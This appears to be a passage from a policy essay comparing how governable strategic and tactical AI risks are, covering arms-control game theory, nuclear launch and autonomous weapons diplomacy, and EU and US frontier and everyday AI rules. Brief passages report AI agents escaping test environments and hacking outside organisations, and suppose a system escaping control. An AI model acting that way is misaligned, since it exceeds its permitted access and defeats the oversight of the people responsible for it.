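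Suppose a year of cheating is worth $20 billion to a state and the agreement is worth $10 billion a year, so G/v is 2. A patient state with a δ of 0.9 will comply if its rivals have at least a 22% chance of catching it in a given year. An impatient state with a δ of 0.6 will cheat even if they are certain to catch it, because the right-hand side can't go above 1.5. The formula shows why monitoring can't make every agreement hold, but it leaves out false alarms and punishment by outsiders, and Dasdan has no measurements of ψ or δ for AI.

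Outsiders who can punish are usually institutions. According to *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter Dafoe wrote in 2022, an institution needs to cover the right territory and subject, represent the people affected, have the necessary expertise and be able to change material incentives. Dafoe expects a new problem to be harder to govern the further it lies from any existing institution that is competent and legitimate.

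### The argument for strategic risks

The argument that strategic risks are easier to govern has four premises: few actors are involved, they depend on physical bottlenecks such as advanced chips, they all want to survive, and the limits they would have to respect are simple to state. If all four are true, a few negotiators could control strategic risks more effectively than thousands of inspectors could control tactical ones.

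Few actors can build the most capable models, and Dasdan cites Mancur Olson's finding that smaller groups coordinate much more easily. Dasdan also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can protect a shared resource when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and its members can monitor one another and apply graduated sanctions. Two great powers form the smallest possible group, but they lack the sanctions. According to Dafoe, no higher authority can make and enforce laws for them, so everybody's last resort is force. Each state arms to feel safe, which makes the others feel less safe. As a result, the world spends about $2 trillion a year on its armed forces.

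International organisations can help with monitoring, but much less with punishment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five security agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it can't impose sanctions itself. The United States and China can each veto the Council's sanctions, so neither needs to fear them in an AI race. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did suspend some of Syria's rights after it used chemical weapons. When Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

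The premise is more plausible for companies, because a government can bind every AI developer in its own country at once. But Saeri and colleagues point out that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation, or to offer to regulate themselves instead. Their experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual at 14–17% for competitive dynamics and for governance failure.

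The bottleneck premise is currently the best supported of the four. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that states can probably see one another's projects, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that the current course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Someone who doubts their forecast could still support building one.

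Barnett and Scher also warn that this visibility could disappear. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less hardware. For example, if the number of chips needed for a given capability halved each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Those chips would fit in a much smaller building, which would be harder for inspectors to find.

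Chips also limit who can train a model far more than who can copy one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Dasdan likewise rates the barriers to entry as high for frontier developers but lower for people who replicate or deploy what those developers have already produced. A bottleneck therefore gives governments only a limited period in which few actors control a capability.

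### Wanting to survive and wanting to win

Rivals in an AI race share an interest in preventing a system from escaping control and killing everyone, because the winner would die too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw hope from such shared dangers and cite two agreements between rivals, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging but imperfect precedent, because industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas Dasdan thinks AI has no close substitute in economic or military use.

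A state that wants to survive may still risk catastrophe to win a race. Suppose it values an agreed slowdown at 50, victory in a race at 100, and a catastrophe at −400. If its rival holds back, racing is better for it than the slowdown whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. This is one condition of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 10%, the state would rather hold back if it could be sure that its rival would too, which game theorists call an assurance game. Mistrust can still lead both states to race, because a state that expects its rival to race faces much of the danger anyway and may prefer at least to win.

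Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes an AI race. Dasdan thinks it plausible that racing is the best choice whatever others do. Katzke and Futerman, whom Dasdan cites, argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a problem of trust. In a model by Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on the inputs, which include how great leaders believe the danger is. Two governments with the same interests could therefore be playing different games because one's advisers put the risk at 5% and the other's put it at 20%. Evidence that convinced the first government the risk was higher might help an agreement more than a better inspection regime would.

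Dafoe estimates how far a rational leader would go, using a model in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives in. If the prize looks as good, compared with the present, as nuclear war looks bad, the leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders might go further. Dafoe mentions overconfidence, national honour and the tendency of each side to see itself as careful and the other as reckless, which gives both a reason to take more risks. (The 33% comes from simplifying assumptions about rational players who understand the game, so it illustrates the danger and doesn't forecast it.)

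A decisive prize also undermines self-enforcing agreements. States that might cheat comply because they fear losing something in later years, but a state that expects one year of cheating to give it a permanent lead won't expect anyone to be able to punish it later. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that some strategic arms-control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might give the winner a durable monopoly may offer no such basis.

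### Simple lines that are hard to check

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, which is about as simple as a rule can be, but it has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposed verification method because it worried about proprietary information.

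Coe and Vaynman, political scientists who studied why arms control is so rare, think the main obstacle is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. A limit on the size of training runs would be easy to write down, but the inspectors checking it might also learn how their rival's best model works, or where to attack the data centre.

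Deciding what the line should forbid is also difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that states don't want to give up valuable civilian uses along with military ones. Chemical inspectors at least have declared factories to visit, but an AI developer could describe almost any large training run as civilian, perhaps truthfully, since the same model can help with both drug discovery and hacking.

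Those who write a rule also have to know that the line is in the right place. Dasdan notes that governments learned from the use of earlier weapons before writing treaties. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and a ban on their use followed in 1925 and a comprehensive convention in 1993. If a rule on advanced AI has to work before the first catastrophe, its drafters won't have 78 years of experience to draw on. Smaller failures, such as the Medicare breach, can supply some experience, but they are a better guide to how agents get out of test environments than to how two governments would behave in a crisis.

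Dafoe concludes that security competition between great powers is "among the hardest dynamics to govern". Compared with nuclear weapons, AI has far more civilian value, its dangerous uses are harder to separate from useful ones, and its ingredients are more widely spread. Its risks are also harder to understand, and compliance is harder to verify. Further advances in AI may keep bringing an advantage, while a country with 299 warheads gains little from one more. Dasdan compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to govern on most of them, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

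This is strong evidence against the claim as it applies to rival states. It is much weaker evidence against the claim as it applies to a few companies under one government, which are also powerful competing actors, so a defense of the claim would do well to start with them.

### Tactical risks have courts, but also crowds

Self-driving cars show tactical risks at their most governable. Dafoe considers existing traffic-safety agencies a natural fit, because the problem resembles what they already do. They can use crash statistics from whole fleets and test the software in simulators. They can also require companies to store and share data from crashes. Courts will have to learn how to divide liability between the maker and the user. All this gives a regulator most of the conditions for governability, including the frequent feedback that a race between states lacks. (One danger is new: an attacker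 might hack an entire fleet at once, so a tactical risk needn't stay small.)

Some tactical risks are easier to govern because their victims know what harmed them. People hurt in a crash usually know the cause, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, and so can't complain to anyone. For risks of this second kind, a rule has to make employers disclose their use of software.

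Despite these advantages, the number of uses makes regulation difficult. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from many earlier reviews, lists the "great scope and ubiquity" of AI among the obstacles to comprehensive regulation, along with the speed at which AI changes and companies often knowing far more about their systems than regulators do. If a country had 20,000 employers using hiring software and 50 inspectors who could each audit 25 employers a year, auditing every employer once would take 16 years, and most of the software would have been replaced by then.

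The inspectors could go to the suppliers instead. If five companies sell nearly all the software, five audits would cover most of it in a few weeks, and a tactical risk would have a bottleneck much like the one in advanced chips. The audits would miss risks that depend on how each employer uses the software. One employer might use a score to decide which applications to read first, and another might reject everybody below 70 without reading their applications. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned moderate to high responsibility for many risks to deployers and users as well as developers. Saeri and colleagues see a possible strength in this because each of them can add a safeguard, but each can also assume that somebody else already has.

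Some tactical risks fail an earlier condition, that people agree on where to draw the line. Dafoe's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a widely used American system wrongly flagged black defendants significantly more often than white ones. Later research found that if reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect system can be equal on every natural measure of fairness.

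A hypothetical example with two groups of 100 defendants shows why. In one group, 50 people will reoffend, and in the other, 20 will. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
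| Chance of a wrong flag for someone who will not reoffend | 20% | 5% |

A person in the first group who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. An engineer could equalise that rate, but only by making a flag mean something different in each group or by catching a different share of reoffenders in each. A regulator has courts, victims, data and the power to fine, but can't write the rule until people agree on which kind of equality they want. Dafoe attributes much of the difficulty of governing algorithmic bias to this lack of agreement.

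Bias in the courts is therefore less like a crash than it seems. In one respect it is also harder to govern than a race between states, because both sides in a race know what a catastrophe would be.

### Which risks should prove governable

Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argue that cooperation between states depends largely on how far their interests coincide, how long they expect to keep dealing with each other and how many states are involved. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds that states must be able to recognise cheating and respond to it. Two of these factors, the number of actors and how far their interests coincide, can also be used to compare strategic and tactical risks.

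Interests count as aligned here if each actor would follow a rule when sure that the others would, and as opposed if some would break it even then. One has to judge alignment before the outcome is known. Otherwise the comparison is circular, because anyone can look at a successful treaty and conclude that the parties' interests were aligned all along.

| | Aligned interests | Opposed interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
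| Few actors | **Strategic:** two states keeping AI-designed bioweapons away from terrorists. Governable if each can check the other. **Tactical:** carmakers and crash safety. Governable now. | **Strategic:** states racing for a decisive lead. Least governable. **Tactical:** a few software suppliers resisting audits. Governable if a court can compel them. |
| Many actors | **Tactical:** hundreds of utilities fixing flaws in their control software. Governable, but slow and expensive. | **Tactical:** fraud with cloned voices. Partly governable, one case at a time. |

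The bottom row has no strategic risks because, by definition, a risk that depends on thousands of actors isn't strategic. Job loss would belong in the bottom right, since a company that automates gains an advantage whether or not its competitors automate too.

These predictions support the claim for many risks in the left-hand column. Two states that fear the same terrorists have fewer people to persuade than a regulator overseeing hundreds of utilities, many of which are willing to act but lack the money or staff. In the right-hand column, strategic risks are harder to govern than tactical ones if the powerful actors are states. A government can arrest some fraudsters and force a supplier to disclose its records, but nobody can do either to a great power. Frontier companies in a single country fall in between, because their interests may be just as opposed but a government can punish them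 if it is willing to.

Some results would count against the comparison. If two states agreed to limit a race that each thought it could win, and kept to the limit for years, opposed interests would matter less than the table implies. If states repeatedly failed to agree even though they wanted the same thing and could verify each other's compliance, having few states involved would be less of an advantage. Diplomacy over nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons is a military test of the comparison, and rules on chips and frontier models are a civilian one.

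A risk can also move from one cell of the table to another. Oye suggests that states can alter payoffs and lengthen the period over which they expect to deal with each other. For example, they might carry out a large agreement in small monthly steps, so that a state gains very little by cheating in any one month. That could move a race towards the left of the table. Publishing a powerful model moves a risk downwards, and nobody can reverse it. Before publication, the attackers who planned to shut down the power grids might have needed access to a model held by one of a few companies. Afterwards, they and anyone else who might try the same thing need only a copy.

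## A military test: nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons

Armies distinguish strategic weapons, such as the long-range nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers with which one country could destroy another, from tactical weapons, which are for winning a particular fight. Military AI therefore offers a fairly clean test of whether strategic risks are easier to govern than tactical ones. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would be a strategic risk in the military sense, and also in the governance sense, because the leaders of nine nuclear-armed states could rule it out. Letting a drone choose whom to kill is a tactical risk in the military sense, and mostly in the governance sense too, because the danger differs from weapon to weapon and dozens of armies may come to have such weapons.

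These two cases give the claim limited support. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after more than a decade of talks, 128 states couldn't agree even to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. But Biden and Xi may have given up something neither of them wanted, and they agreed only to a sentence in a summit statement, which is much less than a treaty.

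### What the rules would have to cover

An order to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions in the American process: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. These functions depend on many sensors, radios, command posts, procedures and people, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems. Shanahan, an American general, writes that a leader might have weeks to deliberate, or only minutes if the plan is to launch on warning of an attack. A rule that only humans may order a launch covers deciding and perhaps directing. It still allows AI to monitor the situation and draw up the plans from which the leader chooses.

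The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Suppose an officer sends out a drone programmed to destroy any tank it recognises along ten kilometres of road. The officer knows roughly where the drone will attack but not which vehicle or when, and can't see whether an ambulance is parked next to the target. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone might have seen the ambulance.

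### When states accept limits on weapons

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds when states want it and it is feasible. States want to limit a weapon if it seems horrible (because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely) and has little military use. Most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre think this is because nuclear weapons are much more useful.

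The feasibility of a limit depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many states have to take part. Complete bans are the clearest limits, and in wartime states have generally kept to them better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States may be unable to comply because governments don't fully control their armed forces. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain bombed only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

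Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because they fear that rivals will answer a violation in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between states, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The Biden–Xi statement therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because it isn't a treaty.

Here is how the two cases compare on these conditions. Most of the entries are judgements.

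| Condition | AI ordering a nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Low for most states, higher for one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike | High: quicker reactions |
| Horribleness | Extreme | Disputed |
| Clarity | Good for the final order, poor for the advice that leads to it | Poor: states disagree about how much human control is enough |
| Ability to comply | Good: few people handle launch orders | Poor: many weapons, and soldiers under fire |
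| Verification | Almost none | Weak |
| States needed | Nine, and two could start | Dozens |

Limits on AI would be hard to verify in both cases. Lamberth and Scharre expect that a rival couldn't see whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Inspections of autonomous weapons would help only a little, because a state could update the software after the inspectors left, and an autonomous weapon can look just like a non-autonomous one. One alternative is to ban a visible class of weapon, such as all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Inspectors could check that easily, but armies would have to give up human-controlled drones too.

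Dasdan's condition for self-enforcing agreements helps explain how a promise that nobody can check might still hold. For a patient state, with a δ of 0.9, the right-hand side of the inequality is nine times the yearly chance that others notice cheating. If that chance is only 1%, the state will comply as long as its gain from a year of cheating is no more than 9% of the agreement's yearly value to it. A state with no wish to automate its launch decisions would gain nothing by cheating, so it would comply. But if a year of secretly using autonomous weapons were worth as much to an equally patient state as a year of the agreement, its rivals would need at least an 11% chance of noticing for it to comply.

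### Nuclear launch: one sentence in 2024

Governments promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi did. In a 2022 working paper for the UN, France, Britain and the United States committed to maintaining "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions, without mentioning AI. The US State Department then put similar wording into a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines for states. Shanahan points out that the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

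When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Within days, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) noted that the statement wasn't binding and that a formal agreement would require the two countries to define autonomy.

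*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that almost two years later there were still no agreed definitions, and the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained discussions about how to put the principle into practice. Older nuclear agreements were also in trouble. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House thinks AI may be a more promising subject for nuclear diplomacy than warhead numbers. It describes an algorithm launching weapons on its own as "relatively easy to disavow", but says governments have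 made no formal commitments to renounce it.

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list includes nothing about AI in weapons. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, because neither includes verification or enforcement.

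Such a channel could still be valuable. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or "SI", in a CNBC interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that destroys a single truck on its own would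 break a rule about "any military decisions" but probably not a rule about major operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving every target or just switching the system on.

China's written account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military or nuclear decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. The sentence from 2024 is narrower than Bessent's version, but the White House published it, and it clearly states which decision it covers.

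### Autonomous weapons: how "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a legally binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though Jurist describes them more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

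Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the proposal became weaker, though Løvold openly wants a treaty. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 earlier in the week, but by Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text on the screen at about 2 am on Saturday, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3.30 am.

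The conference agreed only that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts now have a text to write, but the United States and Russia can each veto its content and its legal form, so they have little reason to concede in 2028 what they refused in 2026.

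Bessent gave his interview on the Friday of that week. A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would outlaw most fully autonomous weapons, and American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules on those weapons. The US government probably either meant Bessent's narrower wording or didn't think the agreement constrained its weapons.

### Giving up what nobody wants

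In 2024 the Center for AI Policy predicted that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on autonomous weapons. It reasoned that automation can give an army a decisive advantage on the battlefield, which a state would lose by agreeing not to use it. The prediction has held so far, but it is based on what states want and would be equally sound if there were fifty nuclear powers.

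A promise lowers a risk only to the extent that it changes what someone does. Suppose that without the 2024 statement, there was a 1% chance that the United States or China would hand launch decisions to AI within ten years, and that the statement cut this chance to 0.9%. The statement would have removed a tenth of that risk. If neither country would ever have handed launch decisions to AI, the statement did not reduce the risk.

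Outsiders can't see enough of these systems to be sure what the nuclear powers intend. In September 2025, Shanahan knew of no evidence that any of them meant to build AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, had said that China, Russia and the United States were already installing AI for data analysis and decision support in nuclear command systems. Kimball also described a race to integrate AI into these systems in 2026. These writers disagree about AI that advises, but none of them describes a government that wants AI to give the launch order, so Biden and Xi quite likely gave up very little.

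An agreement that changes nothing now could still matter later. Shanahan expects states to become more likely to automate if no agreement or norm discourages it, and Lamberth and Scharre note that it can be easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it. For example, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space. If AI eventually lets one country track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the threatened government might want to respond faster than a human can. Its rivals and its own generals could then cite the 2024 statement against automating the response. But cheating would also have become advantageous, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

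### From the battlefield to the launch order

Klare and Liang argue that promising to keep a human "in the loop" does not address a more likely route to nuclear war. Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, meaning they share things such as command networks. The American plan to link conventional command networks includes connecting them, where appropriate, to nuclear ones.

In one scenario, two nuclear-armed countries are at the start of a war, and one plans limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Human planners would normally check whether a target also serves nuclear forces. AI software that helps write the plan might give this too little weight if its programmers coded it badly or trained it on incomplete data. A missile then hits a command post that controls both tanks and nuclear missiles. To the country that owns the post, this looks like the start of an attempt to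 disarm it. With only a few minutes to decide, an alarming map and a short list of options, its president orders a nuclear strike. Because a human made that decision, the launch does not violate the 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Autonomous weapons could cause a similar crisis without anybody planning a strike. Klare and Liang imagine a faulty drone damaging a nuclear missile launcher while both sides are already on high alert. Even unarmed reconnaissance drones near the launchers might look like the first wave of an attack. Shanahan adds that leaders tend to trust machines too much under pressure and may not know that AI shaped the intelligence they receive.

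These claims rest mostly on reasoning about what could happen. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in their 2025 war, and gives this as an example of the kind of attack that AI-enabled targeting could bring about. Perry World House mentions only airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and in any case the war ended within days without nuclear use. Shanahan writes that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command and control in a real crisis. AI might also prevent some false alarms by improving early warning, but Shanahan thinks that much faster decisions, or less human involvement in them, would probably do more harm than good.

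If the mechanism is real, some of the best measures against nuclear war are rules about non-nuclear weapons. Klare and Liang want any autonomous weapon to switch itself off when it loses radio contact with its human controllers. They also want a human to stand between the systems that detect an attack and those that authorise a launch. States could adopt the switch-off rule in Geneva, but talks about autonomous weapons have been mainly about the laws of war and much less about nuclear risks.

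This changes the comparison of benefits per dollar, because the expected loss from autonomous weapons has to include a share of the loss from nuclear war, even if such a war is unlikely. A government that considered the nuclear danger settled in 2024 would leave out that share and spend too little on governing autonomous weapons.

### What else differs between the cases

Part of the gap between the two outcomes comes from judging them by different standards. Neither issue has a treaty. Nuclear launch has the non-binding statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, and autonomous weapons have the voluntary guidelines in the Political Declaration. Diplomats in Geneva failed to agree on a treaty, which is much harder than agreeing on a statement like the one in Lima, and nobody has yet persuaded the nuclear powers to sign a binding, verifiable ban on automated launch.

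The cases also differ in how many states have to agree, how useful the forbidden thing is, and whether two leaders or 128 delegations are in the room. Any of these could explain the result. Two older agreements help to separate them a little:

| | Low military value | High military value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strategic** | AI ordering a nuclear launch: non-binding statement | Long-range nuclear forces: New START expired with no successor |
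| **Tactical** | Blinding lasers: a ban that has held so far | Autonomous weapons: no mandate to negotiate a treaty |

States banned blinding lasers under the same convention in which talks on autonomous weapons have now stalled, so many states were able to agree when the weapon was of little use. New START needed the agreement of only two states, and they let it lapse. Military value fits all four outcomes better than the strategic–tactical distinction does.

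Four hand-picked cases can't establish this. It is also easy to decide that a weapon wasn't very useful after states have given it up. And the number of states probably did matter to New START. The treaty had only two parties, and Perry World House names the nuclear build-up of a third state, China, along with the war in Ukraine, as a reason why efforts to extend it failed. Measuring how much a small number of actors helps would require agreements that covered equally useful weapons and differed mainly in how many states had to sign.

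These cases can't settle how governable AI companies are, either, because companies have a government above them.

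## A civilian test: rules for frontier models and rules for everyday uses

Governments can license, fine and sue companies, which they can't do to one another. If having few actors makes a risk easier to govern, rules for the few companies that build frontier models should be further along than rules for the many thousands of organisations that use AI to hire, lend or award benefits. They are in Europe, but the American frontier laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own safety plans. There is very little evidence that either kind of rule has reduced harm.

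### Rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice that experts drafted in 2025, which Meta refused to sign.

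Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Euronews reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such incidents outside the Act (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

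California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A large developer must publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the developer's duties, for at most $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA.

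New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers get 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers will pay for the office New York is setting up to run the scheme. Both states' fines are small next to the EU's. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum is $300 million, while a first violation in either state costs at most $1 million.

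The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

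The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit. The lightest takes a few weeks and covers one system, while the next takes months and also covers the company's practices. An auditor who starts on 31 December therefore couldn't complete the second level before the board committee is due to meet. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they might be expected to check.

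### Rules for everyday uses

In the EU, the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply to hiring, credit, education and policing from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that companies didn't yet have technical standards and guidelines explaining how to comply. If the city that wrongly refused a woman housing benefit were in the EU, the Act's requirements on human oversight and record-keeping wouldn't protect her until December 2027.

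She would still have some protection in the meantime. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The amendment also added some new bans. AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent have been illegal since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

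Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against applicants. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk decisions in 2024 and delayed its effective date in 2025.

New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023. Employers who use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough to fall under the rule. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether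 the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

Older laws apply whether or not a decision involves AI. In 2023 the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for $365,000. The agency had alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in all. An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with different birth dates. The agency relied on a 1967 statute, which it could apply without understanding machine learning.

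| Rule | Target | Trigger | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Large-scale risks specific to the most capable models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office, fines up to 3% of turnover | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe from a single incident | 10^26 operations, most duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force |
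| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies' internal safety controls | Signing it | None | First deadlines on 31 December |
| EU high-risk rules | Errors and bias in listed uses | The use of the system | Mostly national authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York City hiring law | Bias in hiring software | Use of an automated tool | City consumer agency | In force |
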